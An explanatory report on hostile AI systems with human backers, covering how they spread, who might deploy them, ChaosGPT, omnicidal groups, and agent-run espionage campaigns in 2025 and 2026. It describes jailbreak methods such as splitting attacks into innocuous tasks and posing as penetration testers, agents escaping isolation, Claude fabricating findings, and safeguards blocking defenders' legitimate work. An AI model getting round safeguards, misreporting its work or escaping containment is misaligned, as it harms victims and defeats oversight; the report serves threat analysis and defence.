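# Who Would Deploy Hostile AI Systems, and How Such Systems Would Spread

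## What counts as a hostile AI system with human backers

An AI system is hostile if its goals or instructions direct it to harm, attack or rob people or institutions. Some of these systems have human backers, meaning people who build, launch, fund, host or promote them. A backer can be a thief, a spy agency, an army or one person with a grudge. The important questions about each system are who backs it and why, how it spreads from machine to machine or from owner to owner, and what slows it.

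The definition depends on what a system does, whether or not it has anything like desires, so a program that empties bank accounts is hostile. "Hostile" describes the whole system rather than the AI model at its core, because the same model may summarise contracts for one customer and probe a hospital's network for another, depending on the instructions and tools each customer gives it. Bad results alone don't make a system hostile. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice does harm, but it doesn't qualify because nobody directed it to harm the patient.

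### Tools, launched agents and sheltered agents

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) distinguishes tools, which people use for their own ends, from agents, which act by themselves toward an open-ended goal. An AI agent in this sense is a model that has access to a command line, a browser or some accounts, and works through many steps without close human supervision. There are three possible relations between such an agent and the people behind it.

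A person using a directed tool decides every step. For example, a hacker asks a model for a piece of code, reads it, runs it, checks the result and asks for the next piece. If police arrest the hacker, the attack stops immediately.

A launched agent needs a person only at the start, to write down a goal and connect the tools. Someone did this in 2023 with ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to "destroy humanity". Such an agent can then run without the launcher's attention, even if the launcher is jailed, for as long as someone pays for the processors.

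A sheltered agent has aims that none of its present helpers gave it, meaning only that its behaviour consistently tends in a direction nobody chose. People still help it, either by giving it a server or by publicising it, as users do when they pass a chatbot persona's messages from forum to forum. Removing one helper achieves little if others are willing to step in.

These categories describe a program's relation to people rather than a type of software, so one program can pass through all of them. A gang might launch an agent that keeps running after the gang is gone, and a stranger who finds it might decide to keep it going.

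In July 2026, several of OpenAI's test agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI described these in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) as "dangerous actions that no human directed". An escape of that kind has no human backer, so it falls outside the subject of this report.

It is debatable whether hostile systems with human backers are more dangerous than systems that become harmful by accident. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, argued that they are the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a system designed to do harm can also have every fault that arises by accident in other systems. That seems right if the two systems are equally capable, but they usually aren't. The organisations with the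 most money and the strongest models are trying to build harmless ones, so an accident can involve a more capable system than most criminals could obtain.

### What someone has to copy

A hostile system spreads when a second working copy starts up somewhere new, and a working copy needs five things.

The weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and for practical purposes they are the model. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. The harness is ordinary software that provides tools and memory, so that a model that otherwise only produces text can act as an agent. The instructions tell the agent what to do, and can be a few pages of plain English. Credentials are the passwords, keys and accounts that give the agent access to other systems,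 including paid AI models. Compute is the processors that run all of this, mostly graphics processors (GPUs).

Four of these are files or strings of text that cost almost nothing to copy, but each new instance of a hostile system also needs time on a physical processor, which someone has to buy, rent or steal. This is a large part of why such systems don't multiply as freely as ordinary computer viruses, which run on whatever machine they infect.

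The parts of a hostile AI system can be separated, as a case from the summer of 2026 shows. Researchers at the security firm Symantec had put a decoy on the internet that looked like an unprotected AI model, and the operators of a criminal agent sent it the agent's entire working instructions, including definitions of the tools it was to use. They sent no weights because they expected to find a model already running. "Running a model always costs someone money", the Symantec team observed, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), and when attackers use a stranger's model, the stranger pays.

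A hostile AI system can spread by copying all of itself, including its weights, as AI agents have done with their own weights in laboratory tests. The copy then doesn't depend on anyone else's model. The system can also copy only its harness, instructions and some credentials, and connect them to a model that somebody else runs. This is far easier, but it works only while the access lasts.

### Behind a provider or on the backer's own machine

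How long the access lasts depends mostly on who holds the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access to AI models, ranging from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may take and use without restriction. The important threshold for the spread of a hostile system is whether outsiders can download the weights.

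Short of that step, a provider runs the model on its own machines and sells access. Customers send requests in and get answers back. The provider can watch what they do, change the model, refuse certain requests or throw a customer out. Past that step the model is open-weight, and its maker has no such powers. (Open-weight is a looser term than open-source, since most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code to themselves.)

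Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had turned out to have a dangerous flaw, OpenAI could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it again.

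Supporters and opponents of open weights agree that nobody can recall weights once they are released, but disagree about whether openness is worth the risk. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August 2026, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Supporters argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders find flaws which a single company would miss. They have a good example from the month the letter came out. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the break-in, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it, so they used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Center for AI Safety's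 *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that attackers generally gain more than defenders do. A model might speed up a vaccine against a pathogen that someone has released, for example, but many people would still die waiting for it.

Suppose a small gang runs an agent to break into company accounts, using a model from a provider whose staff notice and close the gang's account. The agent stops mid-task, and the gang loses the model and any credit left on the account. The gang may also be exposed, because the provider could see what the agent was doing and can report it. But the gang keeps the harness, the instructions, the list of targets and everything it has stolen.

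The gang may not be out of business for long, because a new account is cheap. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found a service, Jet Night, reselling access to leading models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. The researchers believe Jet Night can only make a profit with stolen keys. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story. The gang could also switch to a different company's model. A Chinese influence operator described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* was already using more than one.

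Closing accounts still has some effect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned in connection with malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A provider can therefore find many such users, although this figure doesn't measure how many soon returned. Stolen access is also unreliable. Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers, probably because the owners of the stolen keys discovered the theft and cancelled the keys.

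If the gang instead runs the same agent on its own machine with an open-weight model, there is no account to close. The model's maker doesn't know the gang exists, has no record of what the agent does and couldn't stop it. The police can seize the machine, the internet company can cut the connection, and the gang's targets can defend themselves, but all of this requires somebody to find the gang first. Even if the police seize the machine, the gang loses only the hardware and any files it hadn't backed up, because it can download the weights again.

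This independence has two drawbacks for the gang. The first is that it needs processors, and a model the size of Kimi K3 won't run on anything an individual is likely to have at home. Hadley calls that a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, because one well-equipped operator in a permissive country could run the model and sell access to everyone else. LB.ua also describes criminal and state-linked groups that get around the need for their own processors by breaking into companies' cloud servers and installing their own models there. The second drawback is that the model is less capable. When British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack in July 2026, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. A backer who wants the strongest model has to accept a provider's supervision, steal someone's access,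 or wait some months for the open-weight models to catch up.

Stealing the weights would remove that choice, since the thief would have a leading model with no one supervising its use. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

### Who would want one

Long before any of this was practical, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, drew up a list of who might build a malevolent AI on purpose. It has eleven entries:

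- militaries that want dominance
- governments that want hegemony, control over people or the fall of other governments
- corporations after a monopoly
- villains out to take over the world
- "black hat" hackers who steal information and resources or wreck infrastructure
- doomsday cults
- depressed people who want to die by AI
- psychopaths who want a place in the history books
- criminals who want a proxy to carry the risk and the responsibility
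- people who deny that AI is dangerous and set out to show it, without taking care
- unethical AI safety researchers who need a dangerous system to justify their funding

The paper calls its list "very far from being comprehensive", and the entries are an odd mixture of institutions and states of mind. The deniers don't belong with the rest, because they would cause harm through carelessness rather than intent.

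The list of makers is shorter when they are grouped by motive. Criminals, many of the hackers, monopolists and researchers in need of a grant want money. Governments, and hackers who are after information, want to spy. Militaries, and any government that wants to bring down another, want these systems for war. Cults want destruction for its own sake, and psychopaths and the suicidal fit more loosely in the same group. Would-be world rulers, and governments that want to control their own people, want power, which is not a separate category here but is closest to war.

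The 2016 list omits another motive, devotion to the AI, perhaps because few people then talked to chatbots regularly. Hendrycks and colleagues added it in 2023. They expected people to form emotional bonds with chatbots, and some of those people to demand rights or autonomy for the chatbots. They also quote prominent AI scientists who look forward to AI succeeding humanity, but holding that opinion is very different from releasing a hostile system, and they name nobody who has done both.

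A backer's motive affects what will slow them down. A thief gives up when the costs exceed the takings, so making stolen access more expensive or less reliable should help. That does much less against a cult that wants the world to end. Spies have budgets but dislike exposure, so a provider's records can deter them somewhat. A devotee of the AI may not think of it as hostile and could see a ban as persecution.

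All of this rests on reasoning. Pistono and Yampolskiy stress that malevolent AI could have many makers, but offer no data on any of them. Hendrycks and colleagues put sociopaths and psychopaths at around 3 percent of the population, but that figure counts people with a trait, hardly any of whom will launch a hostile AI system. We need actual cases to test which of the five motives lead people to act, and how far their systems get.

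Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes individuals seeking money, a state espionage operator, and a hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, with stolen keys. Each kept up a campaign against several victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The report adds that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it. Money and espionage are among the five motives, but the hacktivist fits none of them well.

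## ChaosGPT and the groups that seek mass destruction

Of the five motives, destruction could do the most harm and has the fewest known backers. ChaosGPT, the best-known AI agent with that aim, appeared in a series of online videos in April 2023. Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* identifies its maker only as an anonymous programmer, who may have meant it as a joke or as a warning.

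### What ChaosGPT did

The harness was Auto-GPT, free software that Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, had released less than a week earlier. The user types in a name, a role and up to five goals. The software then repeatedly prompts a language model for a step toward those goals, carries out the step and gives the model the result. ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 through the company's official interface, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. It could browse the web, read and save files, run code and exchange messages with other GPT agents.

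The programmer gave ChaosGPT the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and five goals: to wipe out the human race, rule the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live forever. The programmer also switched on "continuous mode", in which the software runs without stopping for approval. Before running in this mode, the software displayed a warning, quoted by The Quint, that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

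The first video was posted on 5 April, according to Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet trends. In the video, as described in Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also enlisted a second GPT-3.5 agent to research weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick the agent into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching Google. When Vice looked, the only effects on the outside world were two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

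In a second video, ChaosGPT ranked its goals by how achievable they were and settled on manipulation. It planned to read and answer replies to its tweets and look up techniques for influencing people, while concealing its purpose. Its printed notes included a reminder to keep the manipulation legal. ChaosGPT then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed", with hashtags about domination and control. The account had about 2,600 followers by then and later reached about 10,000, though Futurism guessed that most had come to watch.

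### Which of its limits still hold

ChaosGPT failed for several reasons, and some of them have aged better than others.

ChaosGPT was bad at long tasks. Agents of that generation lost track of what they had already done and got stuck repeating it, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* noted at the time that they struggled with long-term planning. That limit has mostly disappeared for work on computers, as the government testers' simulated attack and the Hugging Face break-in showed in July 2026.

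ChaosGPT also had no means of doing what its maker asked. It had a search engine and a Twitter account, and its printed reasoning included the remark that destroying humanity might take power and resources "which I currently do not have". An agent of 2026 can acquire more, because it can break into some networks and use what it finds there. It still needs people or machines to build or move a physical weapon, which is probably the most important remaining limit on an agent with a goal like this.

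Whether a refusal like the second agent's would stop a backer depends on whose model the backer uses. Providers train their models to turn down such requests, but the training is unreliable. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed out in 2023 that users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release. A backer with an open-weight model can go further and train the refusals away.

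Finally, OpenAI charged for every step of ChaosGPT's loop, so even in continuous mode the agent could run only as long as someone paid.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called the episode an example of the "unilateralist's curse". If many people can each do something without the others' consent, whether it happens depends on the person most eager to do it, however sensible the rest are. The newsletter warned that once an AI system can cause severe harm, "it only takes one person to ask it". ChaosGPT's maker may have asked for fun, but the danger depends much more on how many people would seriously ask an AI system to cause such harm.

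### Who would want everyone dead

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) complains that researchers on human extinction had studied weapons closely but had paid little attention to the people who might use them. Torres, a philosopher, imagines one world with many doomsday technologies and a peaceful population, and another with a single such technology and a warlike population. Anyone who counted only weapons would wrongly conclude that the first world was more dangerous. Torres calls the neglected subject "agential risk", where an "agent" is anyone or anything that chooses its own actions.

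Torres then asks who would deliberately press a button that killed every human being. Such a person must be willing to die and want everybody else to die too. Torres found no notable group that had met both conditions. Some cults have looked forward to the death of most of humanity but expected to survive it themselves. Others wanted only their own deaths, like the 39 members of Heaven's Gate who killed themselves in 1997, believing that a spacecraft would collect them. Permanently ending modern civilisation without killing everyone would require neither a willingness to die nor a wish for everybody else to die, so more people might attempt it.

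Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later sorted dangerous people by whether they want to cause the death of a large part of humanity, the end of civilisation, an apocalyptic war, or extinction. The distinction is useful because some of these aims are harder to achieve than others. Starting a war may only require provoking two governments that already have weapons, while causing extinction requires reaching every survivor.

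*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI might lead to almost everyone's death by who intended to kill: a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, the AI itself, or nobody. It illustrates the categories with invented stories. In one, countries program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically at the border, and the retaliation escalates into a world war. In another, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and hopes to bargain with the vaccine. The stories show that the categories are conceivable, but not how likely they are. Critch and Tsimerman also count a case as "intentional" whenever someone meant to kill some people and nearly everyone died as a result, though Torres would call many of those cases errors.

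Putting these schemes together leaves four kinds of people or organisations who might seriously try to use an AI system for mass killing.

Apocalyptic cults believe that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), the dangerous ones are those whose members think they must bring about the end themselves, rather than prepare and wait for it. The leader of the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, an American militia, hoped that a race war would hasten the return of Christ. Apocalyptic talk doesn't always reflect a group's intentions, however, because groups such as Islamic State have increased or reduced it as their fortunes and recruiting needs changed.

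Ideological extremists reach a similar conclusion by argument. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto describes humanity as a virus that the planet must be rid of. Strong negative utilitarians hold that only reducing suffering matters morally, which seems to recommend painlessly killing everyone who can suffer. R. N. Smart raised this in 1958 as an objection to the theory, and Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had adopted it as a goal. Later, in 2025, a man used a conventional bomb to attack a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He was an adherent of "efilism", a related view which holds that it would be better if life did not exist.

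An extremist's beliefs can also rule out some weapons. A radical environmental group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own members, so weapons that would leave the planet uninhabitable did not suit its plan.

Lone killers may have no doctrine at all. Torres cites the pair who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. One of the killers had written about wanting to kill all mankind. Torres thinks this category has the most potential members, and Kallenborn and Ackerman agree that among eight billion people at least a handful must want extinction. They are reassured that mass destruction has so far been very hard for one person. It takes a group whose members all share the aim, and few belief systems that call for the end of the world can hold a group together.

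States are at the other extreme, with ample means but hardly any motive. A government wants territory, security and its own survival, and it would lose all three if humanity died out. It could still cause a catastrophe by misjudging how much force it can use. Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophes, has argued that attention to maniacs distracts from the governments and large companies that build dangerous technology. Torres now thinks both kinds of actor deserve study.

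Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near or medium term. When they wrote, nobody had built an AI that outperformed people at every mental task, so they put the immediate risk from terrorists with such a system at zero. If one existed, they thought the risk would depend heavily on whether it needed a data centre or only a laptop. A sympathiser on a laboratory's staff would be a serious threat in either case, and safety standards would do little to stop people who intended to ignore them. They also describe ways terrorists could do harm without such a system. For example, a government might respond to a major attack by hastily removing the safeguards from a powerful AI and sending it after the culprits.

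### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a motive for mass destruction, along with money and scientific training. Shoko Asahara founded it in 1987 and came to believe that Aum had to set off the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The cult turned to violence after it failed to win seats in parliament. Its members sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied viruses and genetic engineering at Kyoto University, and Masami Tsuchiya, who made nerve agents, had studied at the University of Tsukuba.

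The cult's attacks were terrible, but they came nowhere near ending the world or starting the world war Asahara had wanted. In June 1994, members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in an attempt to kill judges who were hearing a case against the cult, and eight people died. On 20 March 1995, they released sarin on the Tokyo subway, partly to disrupt a police investigation, and killed 14 people and injured many more.

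Aum's biological programme was the most extensive uncovered outside a government, but it failed altogether, according to Bleek in *CNS Issue Brief*. The cult kept trying despite repeated failures. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, is the main study of what went wrong and draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. When Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, presented the first edition, he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

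An AI model could give a group like Aum plenty of written knowledge and advice, but it couldn't give Endo practical laboratory skill. That is somewhat reassuring about biological weapons, but much less so about cyberattacks, which need no laboratory work and which an AI agent can carry out entirely by itself. However, a cyberattack would have to disable something like a hospital or a power grid to kill anyone, so these attacks are less deadly as well as easier.

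Even Aum, the standard example of an omnicidal group, may not have intended to annihilate humanity. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the subway attack, some of them in prison, and concluded that they had no such aim. They expected to survive a nuclear war that others would start, and then to hold power in Japan. There are few similar groups to study, so NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, treats Aum as a key data point despite its oddities.

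### Whether such backers are too rare to matter

The best case for not worrying comes from research on ordinary terrorism. In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the essayist Gwern argues that terrorists would behave very differently if they wanted to kill as many people as possible. Simple, well-known methods that need little money or training have killed far more people per attacker than most terrorist plots, yet terrorists prefer elaborate attacks that usually go wrong. In one database of more than 19,000 incidents, only about 35 percent injured anyone. Gwern infers that killing isn't terrorists' main goal.

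Politics doesn't seem to be the main motive either. Gwern, in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, relies heavily on the political scientist Max Abrahms, who studied 28 well-known terrorist campaigns and found that none had achieved its stated goals by attacking civilians. In a larger count of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, 4 percent got what they demanded. Groups also change their political programmes, fight rivals who share their aims, and carry on after their grievances have been settled or their cause is plainly lost. Abrahms's explanation is that people join for companionship. The security writer Schneier, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists*, compares this to why young people join street gangs.

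Gwern adds that real fanatics hardly exist. Most people could do enormous damage if they gave up everything else for it, but they don't because they like being alive and comfortable.

An online discussion, *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, applied this argument to AI. The original poster worried that people who enjoy hurting others might get hold of an AI powerful enough to take over the world. A commenter cited Gwern's two essays and argued that anyone who wants the greatest possible suffering, and is willing to make sacrifices for it, already has more effective options than a mass shooting. Since nobody takes those options, the commenter reasoned, such people must be extremely rare. Another commenter cited a study for the US Justice Department, which found that mass shooters typically have a violent or traumatic background, a recent crisis and a gun within reach. Hardly any have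 an abstract wish to harm humanity. The original poster had not known this, but answered that among eight billion people, one such person might be enough.

The poster had also tried to estimate the probability of this danger, which requires that a malicious person exists, obtains the AI, and uses it to seize control before anyone else can. The poster gave each condition a probability of one half and got one in eight. That estimate deserves no weight, because the poster didn't know the probabilities and used one half as a placeholder.

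Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* makes the reply more carefully. Genocidal people are rare and lack the means to carry out their aims, and both facts have protected the world. If anyone discovers how to build a catastrophically dangerous AI and the method becomes public, such people would have the means, and one or a few of them would be enough. Gwern's evidence concerns only how rare such people are.

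Gwern's argument only partly holds if capable agents are cheap. Some effective means of killing have always been available, but few people have used them, so one more shouldn't produce many new murderers. An agent also offers little to someone who joins a terrorist group for friendship and status. But Gwern attributes the shortage of effective killers partly to the years of dull, lonely discipline that effective killing requires, and an agent can take over the dull work. A mass shooter's crisis may pass in weeks, but launching an agent might take an afternoon, and the agent could keep running after the person who launched it had calmed down or died.

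AI agents also weaken Kallenborn and Ackerman's reassuring point about groups. A human accomplice has to share the aim, or at least not report it to the police. Software doesn't have to share the aim, although some models will refuse to help, as the second agent in the ChaosGPT video did.

### The arithmetic of a few willing people

*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) gives a calculation that people sometimes use to judge how few people seeking mass destruction would be few enough. If 500 people out of ten billion have access to a doomsday button, and each has a 1 percent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade, the chance that nobody presses it in a decade is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1 percent, so disaster is about 99 percent likely. The calculation is about accidents, and the 500 is not an estimate of how many people want to destroy the world.

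The same mathematics applies to malicious use if we separate willingness from ability. Let *N* be the number of people who would seriously try, *a* the share of them able to launch a sufficiently capable agent, and *p* the chance that each of those able people succeeds within a decade. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Na*). Every number in the following table is hypothetical. The figure of 800 people, one in ten million of the world's population, was chosen for convenience.

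| Willing people | Share able to act | Chance of success for each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1% (8 people) | 1% | 8% |
| 800 | 50% (400 people) | 1% | 98% |
| 800 | 50% (400 people) | 0.01% | 4% |
| 8 | 50% (4 people) | 1% | 4% |

Gwern's argument is about the first column and Bengio's is about the second. If Gwern is right that the number of willing people is closer to 8 than 800, the danger falls from near certainty to 4 percent, even if capable agents are widely available. Good defences also reduce the danger, through the third column, and they work without anyone knowing how many willing people there are. This is a strong practical argument for defences, since nobody can count people who keep such wishes to themselves.

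The third column is also where intuitions differ most. One participant in the online discussion estimated their own odds of befriending a billionaire and, through them, getting control of a world-changing AI at about one in 20 million. Total dedication might improve that to one in 10,000, the figure in the table's third row. The original poster thought a highly motivated person would have much better than a 1 percent chance.

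Real attempts wouldn't be independent. A failed attack can warn defenders and lead them to fix the flaw it used, which lowers other attackers' chances. But if hundreds of people use the same AI model against the same unfixed flaw, they may all succeed. Capable attackers will also differ in ability. A 2020 model of bioterrorism by Sandberg and Nelson treats an attack as a series of hurdles, each harder for those with fewer resources. In that model, most of the risk comes from powerful actors, even though weak ones are far more numerous. Sandberg and Nelson accept that this could change if technology lowered the hurdles, as capable AI agents may do for attacks on computers.

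### What terrorist groups have done with AI

Most writing on terrorists and AI has been about what terrorists might do with it. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) reviewed the field for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute. Some of the research it covered tried to foresee how terrorists could exploit AI. In other studies, the researchers themselves got chatbots to produce harmful material. Such experiments reveal weaknesses in the chatbots, but they don't show that any terrorist has exploited those weaknesses.

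Cook and colleagues expected synthetic images, audio and video to help groups spread their propaganda further. Propaganda appeals to these groups because it brings in recruits and attention and costs little to make, especially if Abrahms is right about why people join. However, a chatbot that produces a poster on request is a directed tool, and it stops producing them when the propagandist stops asking.

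There was less evidence that terrorists used AI to plan attacks. By October 2024 they had used virtual and augmented reality to collect information and rehearse attacks, but nobody had confirmed that they used language models to analyse data. Islamic State had experimented with self-driving vehicles, in which it placed mannequins and imitation heat sources to fool detectors. The 2025 Palm Springs bombing was a later case of planning with a chatbot. Federal investigators said that the bomber had asked an AI chat program about explosives. His ideology favoured the end of life, and he used the model roughly as he might have used a search engine.

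The known backers of autonomous agents, such as those in Anthropic's report of September 2026, have motives other than causing mass death. Groups that do want mass death may have little interest in agents that steal data, or may lack the skill to run them. But Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models. If a cult ran an agent on its own machines, investigators might learn of it only after an attack.

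## Two espionage campaigns run by AI agents: Claude Code in 2025 and Taiwan in 2026

Spies have done far more with AI agents than people who want mass destruction have. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using its Claude models to break into companies and government agencies. In July 2026 an operator whom nobody has publicly identified sent a team of agents into the Taiwanese government's computer systems. Agents carried out most of both operations. The 2025 group depended on a model that Anthropic ran and could switch off, but the Taiwan operator built its agents from free public software.

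### How the 2025 campaign worked

Almost all public knowledge of the earlier campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had breached "a handful" of them.

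The group used Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets Claude write programs and run commands on a computer, and built its own harness around it. Claude split each attack into small jobs and passed them to other instances of itself, which carried them out with ordinary, freely available security software. Each job looked like a routine technical request and didn't reveal the larger purpose to the instance doing it.

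The operators also falsely told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. This kind of legitimate work, called penetration testing, involves many of the same steps as an intrusion. The main difference is that the network's owner has agreed to it, which a model cannot easily check.

An attack began when a person gave Claude a target. Claude surveyed the target's network, looked for weaknesses, prepared a way in and wrote up its findings. If a person approved the attack after reading them, Claude broke in, collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened. It needed further approval to use the passwords on especially sensitive systems. It then searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service, and a person chose what to take. Claude kept records throughout so that another operator could take over later. Anthropic found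 signs that the group passed its continuing access to other teams once the first intrusion had achieved its goal.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one of the two typical sequences its report describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest human times went with the shortest Claude times, and the longest with the longest, people supplied about 3 to 5 percent of the working time. Anthropic puts human effort across the whole campaign higher, at 10 to 20 percent, probably because that figure also covers setting up each operation.

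People had to check Claude's claims as well. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the 2025 campaign

Anthropic believes the 2025 Claude Code campaign was the first documented cyberattack to run largely without human intervention at scale. Others were less sure that it should be called autonomous. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* cites researchers who said the 2025 campaign still needed significant human work. The 80 to 90 percent figure is a share of actions, some of which matter much more than others. People chose whom to attack, when to break in and what to steal. The campaign could not have happened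 without these decisions, though they took only minutes.

Anthropic's main reply is that the operation made thousands of requests at its peak, several every second, which is faster than anyone could type. That speed rules out a person dictating each step, but it is weak evidence of judgement, because a simple scanning program can work just as fast. The better evidence is that, between approvals, Claude worked out which stolen passwords opened which systems in an unfamiliar network, and which of a company's files a foreign government would want. Those tasks take more than a fixed script.

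The campaign's success is also debatable. Most of the 30 or so targets seem to have kept the group out, but Anthropic lists major technology companies and government agencies among those the agents got into. A spy agency doesn't need to get in everywhere, and the failed attempts took little of the operators' own time.

The hardest doubt to answer is about the evidence. The report names no victims, doesn't explain why Anthropic blames the Chinese state, and includes none of the technical traces that would let another security firm recognise the group. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it recommends AI, and Claude in particular, for defence against such attacks. Still, a company has little reason to invent a story in which its own product breaks into government agencies. Later cases that other firms uncovered make the account of how the agents worked easier to believe, but the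 attribution to the Chinese state still depends on Anthropic's word.

When news of the Claude Code campaign came out, security experts had been predicting for months that fully autonomous attacks were 12 to 18 months away, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). The Taiwan campaign came eight months after that news.

### How Anthropic closed the accounts

The operators' cover story let them start the attack, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and shared its findings with the authorities. It also improved its software for detecting malicious use and began work on systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

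The bans cut the group off from Claude, but the group presumably kept its harness. The harness connected the model to the attack tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that other companies' models can also use. Where the group had already handed access to another team, closing a Claude account did not remove that team from the victim's network. The victim had to do that, so Anthropic's warnings may have mattered as much as its bans.

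### Four days in Taiwan

Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million cyberattacks a day from China on hospitals, banks and other key infrastructure in 2025, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). Most of these were presumably trivial probes. The operation of July 2026 was much more serious.

The Israeli security firm Dream discovered the Taiwan campaign through an online archive of nearly 1,400 of the agents' working files. Dream used the files to reconstruct the campaign, which ran from 1 to 4 July in 12 waves. According to *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by the security company Tenable, the agents started from a single government website, mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. Blanchard and Satter report that the records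 came from the justice ministry. The agents then targeted a nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies, a government email system and some of the government's IT suppliers. The passage from Dream that CyberScoop quotes describes only scanning these targets for weaknesses, although some accounts suggest that the agents broke into them.

The harness combined two free, public programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, which do for current models roughly what Auto-GPT did for those of 2023. OpenClaw is popular with people who have no interest in hacking. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs had published an article about it in March 2026, in which users described everyday uses such as managing a calendar. The article also raised the question of whether such a convenient helper might leave users' computers open to intruders.

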